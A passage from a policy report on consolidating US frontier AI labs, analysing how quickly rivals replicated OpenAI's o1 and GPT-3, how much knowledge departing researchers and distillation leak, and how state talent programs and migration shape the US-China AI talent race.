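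The government could not take back models that people had already downloaded. Mozilla says Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Even if Congress passed one later, copies would remain around the world, as would many chips sold before the merger.

A fixed limit on computing would also become less effective every year. Suppose the government allowed outsiders one percent of the computing that a frontier model needs today, and better methods cut the computing needed by a factor of 2.1 each year. Outsiders could then match today's frontier in about six years, or sooner if departing researchers brought better methods. To keep outsiders from reaching a dangerous capability, the government would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered machines that many ordinary companies own.

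## How fast rivals copied OpenAI's o1, and what a departure adds

AI labs need know-how as well as chips, but they often work out a rival's methods without hiring anyone. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept the training method secret. The Chinese lab DeepSeek published a working method 130 days later, so a researcher who left OpenAI after the announcement could have saved a new employer a few months at most. The same researcher could be worth much more after a forced merger, because a merged lab would probably publish less and have fewer competitors looking for the same ideas.

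### What OpenAI announced and what it kept back

o1 writes a long chain of thought before it answers a question, while most earlier language models started answering immediately. In the chain of thought, o1 tries an approach, checks it, and tries another if the first fails. OpenAI taught o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, by rewarding good results on many problems.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives scores on the AIME, a 15-question exam for the best high school mathematicians in the United States. GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model, solved 12 percent of the problems on average. o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Its accuracy kept rising with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking about each problem.

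OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the practice problems or the way it scored answers. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. But rivals learned from the announcement that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, and that more of it worked better. Von Kármán thought this kind of hint about the other side's direction was more valuable than secret plans.

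### The method DeepSeek published

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, with a paper about the training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, start with an experimental version called R1-Zero. They trained it in a loop:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a question that has a checkable answer, such as a math problem.
2. A simple program compares each answer with the correct one and gives it a reward, r.
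3. The program works out how much better or worse each answer did than the group: A = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.
4. The training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

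DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without giving it examples of good reasoning to imitate. During training it began to write longer answers and check its own work, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, according to the updated version of the paper. To make R1, DeepSeek started with some readable examples of reasoning, then added about 800,000 selected examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, slightly more than OpenAI had announced for o1.

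DeepSeek's January paper also described two failed approaches. One used a separate model to grade each reasoning step, and the other searched a branching tree of partial solutions. A month earlier, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) had made search central to its roadmap for reproducing o1. An OpenAI researcher could have told a rival in one sentence whether search was worth the effort.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". But DeepSeek did not release its training data, and other labs soon found that its paper left out details they needed.

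### What the other copies had to work out

Several groups had partial copies of o1 before R1 came out. On 20 November 2024, 69 days after o1's announcement, DeepSeek released a preview of a reasoning model that it reported matched o1-preview, the early version OpenAI had released publicly. Two days later, *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) reported beating o1-preview on the AIME by training an existing model on tens of thousands of long solutions obtained from o1. Moonshot published a paper on Kimi k1.5, another reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, in the same week as R1.

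Copies of R1 came even faster. Before the end of January, researchers in California had released TinyZero, which reproduced R1-Zero's behavior in a small model on simple number puzzles. The best-documented copy at a larger scale is *DAPO* (2025), published on 17 March by a team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The team started from the same open-weight model that DeepSeek had used in one of its experiments, so its results can be compared directly with DeepSeek's.

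The team's first attempt, using the published algorithm, scored 30 percent on the AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47. The model had started giving nearly identical answers to the same question, so it stopped exploring. The training also penalized sound reasoning just for being too long. By fixing such problems one at a time, the team raised the score to 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The three-point lead over DeepSeek is only about one question, since the year's two AIME papers have 30 questions in total, but the rise from 30 to 50 is much too large to be luck.

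The last fix added eight points, the most of any. When the model gets all 16 answers right, or all 16 wrong, every answer equals the average and the formula gives no signal. The team therefore dropped those questions and drew new ones until every question in the batch had something to teach. This takes a sentence to explain, and someone from DeepSeek who knew it could have told ByteDance on the first day. (The gain might have been different if the team had added the fixes in another order.)

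ByteDance and Tsinghua took 56 days from R1's release to overcome these problems, so a DeepSeek researcher who had joined them on the first day could have saved them at most 56 days. The team's *VAPO* (2025) improved on DAPO's results in April.

Other groups focused on the data that DeepSeek had withheld. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys their work. DeepSeek had used its 800,000 examples to teach a smaller model to reason, and that model scored 72.6 percent on the AIME. The Light-R1 project reached 73.0 percent with a model of the same size and about 79,000 examples, a tenth as many. But those examples came from R1, so this approach depended on access to R1. Zhang and colleagues also found that only two of the projects had documented proper checks that test questions were not in their training data, so some scores may be too high.

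### Why GPT-3 spread more slowly

Rivals took longer to copy GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in May 2020, even though OpenAI published far more about how it worked. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, reports that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, after seven months. Meta, which set out to replicate GPT-3, took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, which later turned out to be clearly weaker than GPT-3.

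| Original | Copy | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B | 23 months |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| R1-Zero's training method, January 2025 | DAPO | 56 days |

Cottier found that the main obstacle for most groups trying to copy GPT-3 was a lack of computing power, followed by a lack of people with the right experience. Copying GPT-3 meant training a huge model from scratch. To copy o1, a lab could add a stage of training to a model it already had, and by 2024 several companies had a good enough model to start from. The added stage cost DeepSeek only about $294,000 in chip time.

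DeepMind and Google already had the chips and engineers in 2020. Cottier thought they mostly lacked the insight that very large language models would be so useful. He estimated that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have needed about six months to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it. He was 90 percent confident that the figure was between one and 18 months.

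He also estimated how much time smaller pieces of knowledge save. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, probably saved about a month by using GPT-3's published settings. The lack of open training code delayed it by about two months, but delayed Meta, which had more resources and talent, by only about two weeks. So the same knowledge can save a weaker group more time. Yet EleutherAI never matched GPT-3, and its best model used only about a sixth as much computing power.

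Experienced people could also replace some of the computing power. Cottier estimated that a group with a budget of about $2 million would have needed talent and equipment found only at the top three to seven labs, because the budget left little room for mistakes. A group with $10 million would have needed only about four people with two years of experience between them. A departing expert was therefore most valuable to a group that had almost enough chips.

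### How much distillation helped

Some American officials think Chinese labs caught up largely by distilling American models. If they are right, a lab could get much of what it needed from a rival's product without hiring the rival's staff.

DeepSeek denies training R1 on OpenAI's reasoning. R1's base model learned partly from web pages that contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but Guo and colleagues say this was unintentional. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed their paper for *Nature*, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek had not used OpenAI's reasoning. He said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other labs' replications suggested the method was good enough without it.

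The NSA, CISA and FBI disagree. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train R1 and V3, the model R1 was built on. The details fit the original R1 poorly, because most of the models they list, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out months after it, and o1 is not on the list. DeepSeek may have distilled those newer models for later versions. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and distillation a common practice, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times.

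The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from a more recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to train Kimi K3. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts that the June export order kept Fable 5 offline for most of that month and that Kimi K3 was out in July. If the accusation is true, Moonshot had less than five weeks of access, which is long enough to copy some skills in the last stages of training but not to build a model from scratch.

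The best evidence of distillation's value comes from efforts to stop it. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New chip restrictions could now delay the model into 2027. Blocking distillation slowed Z.AI but did not stop it from releasing a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

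Chinese developers are also finding new ways to use American models' output, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Distillation probably did little for R1's central method but has since saved several companies some time and money. It transfers part of a model's abilities, and a lab that depends on it may never learn how to make the next advance. *O1 Replication Journey* ends with a warning about this, even though its best result came from distillation.

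### Calculating marginal leakage

The marginal leakage from a departure is how much sooner the recipient succeeds with the leaver's help than it would have alone. It is zero if the recipient lacks the computing power to use the knowledge, as EleutherAI did when it tried to replicate GPT-3.

In a hypothetical example, rivals would discover one secret in four months and another only after two years. A researcher who leaves today would need two months to get either method working at a new company.

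| Situation | Four-month secret | Two-year secret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The leaver starts work at once | 4 − 2 = 2 months | 24 − 2 = 22 months |
| The leaver first spends six months on paid leave | 0, because the company already has it | 24 − 8 = 16 months |
| The company has to wait 12 months for enough chips | 0, because it would be waiting anyway | 24 − 12 = 12 months |
| The company never gets enough chips | 0 | 0 |

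The departing researcher knows the same amount in both columns, but the two-year secret is worth 11 times as much to the company. Paid leave eliminates the leakage of the four-month secret, but most of the leakage of the two-year secret remains.

When a researcher changes labs, nobody can observe when the new lab would have succeeded alone. But DeepSeek released R1 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, so a researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepSeek on the day of the announcement could have saved it at most 130 days. The true saving would probably have been much smaller, because DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released only in late December 2024. Even with perfect instructions, DeepSeek could hardly have finished R1 much before then.

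A researcher who had left OpenAI earlier might have saved a rival much more time. Press reports in November 2023 described a secret OpenAI reasoning project called Q*, which many people later linked to o1. Fourteen months after those reports, DeepSeek published R1. A researcher who had joined a well-equipped rival at the end of 2023 could have told it that the approach was promising before OpenAI made that public. But OpenAI may not have been sure of that itself at the time, so the rival would probably have saved less than 14 months.

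### Whether the ideas are already in the air

The history of o1 gives a good deal of support to some people's view that departures hardly matter because several labs tend to reach the same idea at about the same time. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek published the algorithm it later used for R1. DeepSeek and Moonshot then published similar methods within days of each other. Copying R1 didn't depend on hiring its inventors either. DeepSeek's updated R1 paper marks the authors who had left the company, and none of the 18 core contributors is among them.

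But DeepSeek and Moonshot both knew from OpenAI's success that a model like o1 was possible. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the biggest help to those who copied it, ahead of free computing and open software tools. If a lab keeps quiet about a success, its rivals don't get this help, but a single departing researcher can provide it without revealing any technical detail.

The opposing view is that published recipes leave out the failed experiments and the judgment that save the most time. ByteDance's first score of 30 shows that the omissions were serious. Its team still overcame them in eight weeks, but it was strong and had plenty of chips and a published target. A weaker group, or one with no target score to show that something was missing, might have given up or settled for 30.

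The two views can both be true if the value of experience depends on how many capable groups are working on a problem and how much they tell one another. In 2025 there were many such groups, and they published often. When a method had already appeared in a paper, a departing researcher could supply only the missing details, which saved a rival weeks or a few months. They could also supply the main idea if nobody outside the lab knew about the method.

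### If a merged lab stops publishing

Forced consolidation would probably end most publication by the labs it covered, since one of its aims is to confine dangerous methods. It would also leave fewer independent teams looking for new methods. An idea that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might each have found within a few months would be known only to the merged lab, and outside rivals might take much longer to find it. Each researcher who left would therefore take more valuable knowledge with them than before.

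Suppose there is a 50% chance today that someone takes a four-month secret to a capable rival. The expected leakage is 0.5 × 2 months, or one month. If a merger turned it into a two-year secret, the merged lab would have to cut that chance below 5% to keep the expected leakage from rising. Exit interviews and bonuses alone would probably not achieve this.

Although each departure leaks more after a merger, the knowledge may not spread faster overall. Before the merger, every capable rival has the method after four months. After it, one rival gets the method early from the leaver, and the others wait up to two years unless that rival publishes it or loses staff of its own. A government that mainly wanted fewer groups to have the method could reasonably accept this. But if it feared one particular foreign lab, and the leaver went there, the merger would have given that lab a long lead over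 every other lab outside the merged one.

Most secrets would probably not last two years. That is longer than the top of Cottier's range for GPT-3, and the number of capable labs has grown since 2020. R1, Kimi k1.5 and DAPO all came from China, and an American merger would not stop Chinese labs from experimenting or publishing. If a secret lasted six months, Cottier's central estimate, a departing researcher who needed two months to reproduce it would save a rival four months, which is still twice the saving for the four-month secret.

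### Other ways the knowledge gets out

A merged lab would lose knowledge by other routes too, and it could close some of them more easily than others.

| Route | What a rival gets | What a merged lab could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published papers | The main method, usually with few failures | Stop publishing |
| Distillation | Some of the model's abilities, but not the training method | Restrict who can use the model |
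| Theft or intrusion | Whatever is in the files: weights, code or records of experiments | Guard one organization more heavily |
| A departing researcher | The main idea, remembered failures and judgment | Persuade people to stay, or delay their next job |

Cottier thought publication, replication and small improvements on earlier work explained most of the spread of models like GPT-3. He found no sign that spying or leaks by staff had mattered, although people who steal information successfully rarely reveal it.

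Theft could do more damage than any single departure. Nobody can remember thousands of experiments, but a stolen archive could include all of them, failures as well as successes. A merged lab could afford better security than a startup and would have fewer sites to protect. It would also be a more attractive target, since an intruder might find the work of every former lab in one place.

These routes also affect one another. A stolen training recipe is more useful to a lab that has hired someone who can explain it, and what a departing researcher remembers is more useful if the new lab can check it against the latest model's answers. If a merged lab stopped publishing and limited access to its models, rivals would have more reason to steal from it.

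## State programs that recruit researchers from abroad

A researcher who refuses to join a merged lab may get an offer from another government. A talent recruitment program is a state scheme that offers researchers abroad money or other incentives to come and work in the country. China runs the best-known programs, which have brought thousands of Chinese scientists home but recruited very few foreigners. The best-documented moves from American AI labs to Chinese companies look like ordinary company hires. If the United States forced its labs to merge, few Western researchers would probably move to China, but many Chinese researchers could if the merged lab excluded foreign citizens.

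### The Thousand Talents Plan and its successors

The Chinese Communist Party launched the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. Candidates for its main track had to be under 55 and hold a professorship or a senior company job abroad. Recruits received about 1 million yuan (roughly $150,000) on arrival, plus research funds, housing and help with their children's schooling. At first they had to spend at least six months a year in China, but a later track required only two, so a recruit could keep a job abroad.

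These part-time posts worried American officials most, because a recruit who kept a job in an American laboratory also kept learning its newest results. The chemist Charles Lieber held such a post at Wuhan University of Technology while he ran a laboratory at Harvard. According to American prosecutors, his contract entitled him to up to $50,000 a month, about $150,000 in living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory in Wuhan.

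A branch called Young Thousand Talents took only full-time recruits, typically under 40. It made more than 3,500 offers between 2011 and 2017, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). Each recruit got about 500,000 yuan for living costs and 1 to 3 million yuan to start a research group. Foreigners could apply, but Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* notes that very few did.

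Chinese officials stopped publicizing the plan in 2018, after American investigators began looking into its recruits, but kept recruiting under other names. Reuters reported in 2023 that a program called Qiming, run by China's industry ministry, was offering signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. China's main science foundation has a separate fund for researchers under 40 who return full-time. In October 2025 China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers who don't yet have a job offer. A year later, it was still having trouble attracting foreigners, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

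### Who accepted a Young Thousand Talents offer

The best study of these programs is by Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing*. They compared 399 scientists who accepted offers between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who declined. SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from a Stanford University research center, gives these figures for the years before the offer:

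| | Accepted | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Had a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The scientists who accepted offers ranked in the top 15 percent of young, active researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames. But most of them worked in someone else's laboratory, while most of those who declined already had their own.

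Shi and colleagues matched each returnee with a similar scientist who had stayed in academia abroad. After moving, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than their matches. They also published 2.4 times as many papers as last-named author, which in most sciences is the person who runs the laboratory. After adjusting for funding and team size, the ratio fell to 1.4, so those two factors account for about 70 percent of the extra last-author papers. Matching can't rule out every other difference between the groups. For example, people who agreed to move may have been more ambitious. Publication counts also don't show whether China gained anything it would otherwise have lacked.

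A senior researcher at an American AI lab, with a team and a large shareholding, resembles the scientists who declined, while a junior one who has ideas but little say over the lab's computers is more like those who accepted. The equivalent of a new laboratory for the junior researcher would be a large allocation of chips, which American export controls make hard for China to offer.

### Offers from other governments

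Several American allies started recruiting in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting research funding and tightening visa rules. The Gulf states had begun earlier.

| Destination | What it offers | Relation to the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | £54 million for 60 to 80 researchers and their teams over five years | Ally |
| European Union | €500 million for 2025 to 2027, with larger grants for people who move from outside | Mostly allies |
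| Canada | C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers, and a faster route in for holders of American H-1B visas | Ally |
| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Long-term residence, no income tax on salaries, and jobs at state-backed universities and AI companies | Security partners that need American chips |
| China | Bonuses, start-up grants, housing and a visa for young scientists | Rival |

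British funding comes to between £675,000 and £900,000 per researcher, including relocation and the cost of a team. A frontier lab may pay one person more than that in a year. The allied programs mostly fund university research, so they would suit someone who wanted to leave frontier work. Anyone who wanted to continue frontier work in London would need to work at a company with enough computing power.

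The Gulf states can offer researchers computing power as well as a salary. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. That is far more than the roughly 760 older H100s at which the US rule on remote computing for Chinese companies starts to apply. Neither country has an extradition treaty with the United States, and the Emirates have already hired former American intelligence staff for hacking work. But Washington could refuse to license more chips if a Gulf lab began hiring people from the merged lab.

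If a researcher takes a secret to an allied country, the American government can at least ask that country to protect it. But if the government is worried about how many groups can build dangerous models, a new lab in Paris adds to the problem just as one in Shanghai would.

### Moves from American labs to Chinese companies

Wu Yonghui spent about 17 years at Google and became a vice president at Google DeepMind. In early 2025 he joined ByteDance to lead basic research in Seed, its AI model team. No public evidence connects the move to a state program, and Wu has not explained his decision in detail. ByteDance offered him control of a large research group, and it is one of the few Chinese companies with enough money to compete at the frontier.

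ByteDance was already doing well before Wu arrived. In January 2025 it released a model that it compared with GPT-4o, and it helped publish the DAPO method only weeks after he joined. It has since released several generations of models, including Seed 2.0 in February 2026. Wu may have improved them, but outsiders can't tell what he personally contributed.

Yao Shunyu worked on AI agents at OpenAI before moving to Tencent, which named him chief AI scientist in December 2025, when he was in his twenties. The job was much bigger than the one he had at OpenAI. Bloomberg had reported in September that Tencent was offering him up to 100 million yuan ($14 million), which Tencent denied. After rebuilding its training systems, Tencent released a preview of its Hy3 model in April 2026.

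*Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team in a year and that about 30 of them joined Tencent, including the researcher who now heads Tencent's work on images and video. Top specialists in China can earn 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year. So when an American lab loses a researcher to one Chinese company, a second Chinese company may soon hire the colleagues that researcher has taught.

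Another researcher named Yao Shunyu, a physicist by training, left Anthropic in 2025. He attributed about 40 percent of his decision to Anthropic's hostile public statements about China, but he went to Google DeepMind and kept working on frontier models in America. If the American labs had been fully merged, he could not have left one for another.

Some of China's strongest AI companies owe little to people who left American frontier labs. Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, which had the world's best open-weight model in 2026, finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019. The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) reports that Apple wanted him and that he could have gone to Stanford or MIT, but he told his supervisor he would regret it all his life if he didn't try to start a company. He returned to China before OpenAI had described GPT-3, so he can't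 have taken the secrets of today's models with him.

DeepSeek relied even more on people trained in China. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, studied the 356 researchers named on the company's seven main papers and found that more than half had never had an affiliation outside China. Most of those who had trained in the United States had returned to China, and those who had stayed longer in America were not noticeably less likely to return. That last finding covers only people who ended up on DeepSeek's papers, so it is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general.

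Financial Radars' *China's Top Tech Minds Are Increasingly Heading Home* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing headhunters are trying to recruit Chinese-born staff at Meta, Google and OpenAI. The headhunters say China now offers Silicon Valley pay without the trouble of living in America.

### Where leading AI researchers work

The newest figures on migration come from *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. They examined more than 10,000 authors with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, using the same method as MacroPolo's earlier counts. They define a researcher's "origin" as the country where the researcher earned a first degree.

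| | 2022 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share of all researchers working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share of all researchers who are of Chinese origin | 46% | 57% |
| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 57% | 69% |

China moved ahead by training more researchers than before and keeping more of them, not by taking large numbers of researchers from American labs. Among researchers working in the United States, the share with a first degree from China rose by four percentage points, to about 42 percent. Across the full sample, the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from other countries, while China had a net loss of 1,729. Of the researchers who took a first degree in the United States, 89 percent work there.

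Ma and Yang also found 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every American-origin researcher in China, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio compares where researchers already are, though some news reports mistook it for a count of people moving each way in 2025.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) tracked 100 Chinese AI researchers who were at American organizations and had papers at the 2019 conference. By 2025, 87 were still in the United States, ten had returned to China and three were elsewhere, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. At that rate, a merged lab with 1,000 Chinese-origin researchers would lose about 17 a year to China.

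That estimate describes a period when most of them could keep their jobs. The figures also lag behind new policies because many of the researchers decided where to live years ago, as Prokerala's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) points out. Conference authors are an imperfect sample of frontier lab staff.

There are signs that the US is becoming less able to keep Chinese researchers. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes thousands of Chinese academics in all fields leaving, drawn by bigger research budgets and put off by American hostility. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that many Chinese AI researchers have trouble getting visas and avoid trips abroad in case officials won't let them back in.

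### The China Initiative

Some of that distrust dates from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage. Many of its cases against academics concerned paperwork violations, such as failing to tell a university or funding agency about a post in China.

By December 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of whom had Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Prosecutors had won convictions against about a quarter of the defendants, though others were still awaiting trial or living abroad.

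Several of the best-known academic cases failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT in January 2022. In 2024, an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 and acknowledged that the program had created a perception of bias.

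A jury did convict Lieber of lying about his part-time connection to Wuhan and of tax offenses. He served two days in jail and six months of house arrest. In 2025 he took a full-time post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen. His move resembles that of Qian Xuesen, whose detention had strengthened his wish to leave the United States.

In a 2023 study, the sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues used the addresses on scientific papers to count scientists of Chinese descent who had moved from American institutions to ones abroad. The number grew from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021. Departures rose by about 75 percent after the China Initiative began, and about two-thirds of the people who left went to China.

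The initiative can't explain the whole increase. Departures were already rising before 2018, Chinese universities were getting richer, and the pandemic disrupted people's plans. But Xie's team also surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, and 61 percent said they had thought about leaving, though 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. As with the Russian scientists who said they would consider Iran, many more people thought about moving than moved. Still, a policy aimed at a small number of spies made these scientists reconsider staying, even though most of them liked their jobs and wanted to help the country.

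### American limits on foreign talent programs

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars staff of federal research agencies from foreign talent programs. It also requires scientists who apply for federal research grants to certify that they don't belong to a "malign" one. This term covers programs connected to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea that make certain demands, such as hiding the arrangement, recruiting others or handing over intellectual property without permission.

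These rules do not cover a researcher at a private AI lab who has no federal grant, although the lab's own contract probably forbids a second job. A merged lab funded by the government could easily extend the rules to its whole staff. That would deal with part-time arrangements like Lieber's, but it would not stop anyone from resigning and moving to China full-time. It might encourage a few people who would have preferred to work in both countries to move there.

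### China's limits on travel by its own researchers

China also worries about losing knowledge and has responded more forcefully. Its concern grew after Meta agreed in 2025 to pay $2 billion for Manus, a startup with Chinese founders that had moved to Singapore. In March 2026 officials called two of the founders to a meeting in Beijing and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Beijing later forced Meta to undo the deal.

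By May, leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). China had previously applied such rules mostly to executives of state companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics, according to a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

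A regulation that took effect on 15 September lets Chinese officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules and may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could easily interpret such terms broadly. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips. According to Newtalk, this rule was not a complete ban, and it was unclear how many families it covered.

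These restrictions keep knowledge in China but make it harder to recruit from abroad. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home has to consider that the move may be permanent. Those still in China may leave before they become important enough for the government to stop them. The Ukrainian site InternetUA says the same Bloomberg report raised this possibility. Both countries could also learn less from each other. An analyst quoted in CNA's *Talent, not technology, is reshaping the US-China AI race* (2026) said that "the tacit layer" stops moving when fewer people cross borders.

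### Who would choose a state that supervises more closely

A Western researcher who leaves a merged lab because the government supervises it would find closer supervision in China. The Cairo Review describes how Beijing has little need to take over AI companies because it can influence them through party channels, model registration, security reviews and the allocation of computing power. China also expects its technology companies to help its armed forces, which would put off most people who resigned over military work. None of the researchers who publicly left American labs over the Pentagon agreements in 2026 announced a move to China.

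Ma and Yang's data suggest that such moves are rare. In a sample of 10,000 researchers, about 3,400 work in the United States, and about 1,430 of those are of Chinese origin. There is one American-origin researcher in China for every 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, or about 48 in total. That is less than 4 percent of the roughly 1,300 American-origin researchers in the sample. Some of the 48 are probably Chinese citizens who went to college in America.

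A few Westerners might see it differently. Lieber moved after a conviction badly damaged his American career. A researcher who objected mainly to secrecy might prefer a Chinese lab that releases its models' weights over an American lab that publishes nothing, at least while Beijing allows the releases. Someone who mainly wanted money and chips could find both in Abu Dhabi.

Chinese citizens would lose their jobs if a merged lab required security clearances, whatever they thought of state supervision. In China they would have family, a familiar language and several companies competing to hire them. Between a quarter and nearly two-thirds of the Chinese whom the United States detained in the 1950s eventually went home. If a merged lab dismissed 1,000 Chinese researchers and they returned in the same proportions, 250 to 650 would go, compared with about 17 a year at the rate Sheehan found. The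 number could be lower because Canada and Britain would also be recruiting them, but the researchers would all be looking for work in the same few months.
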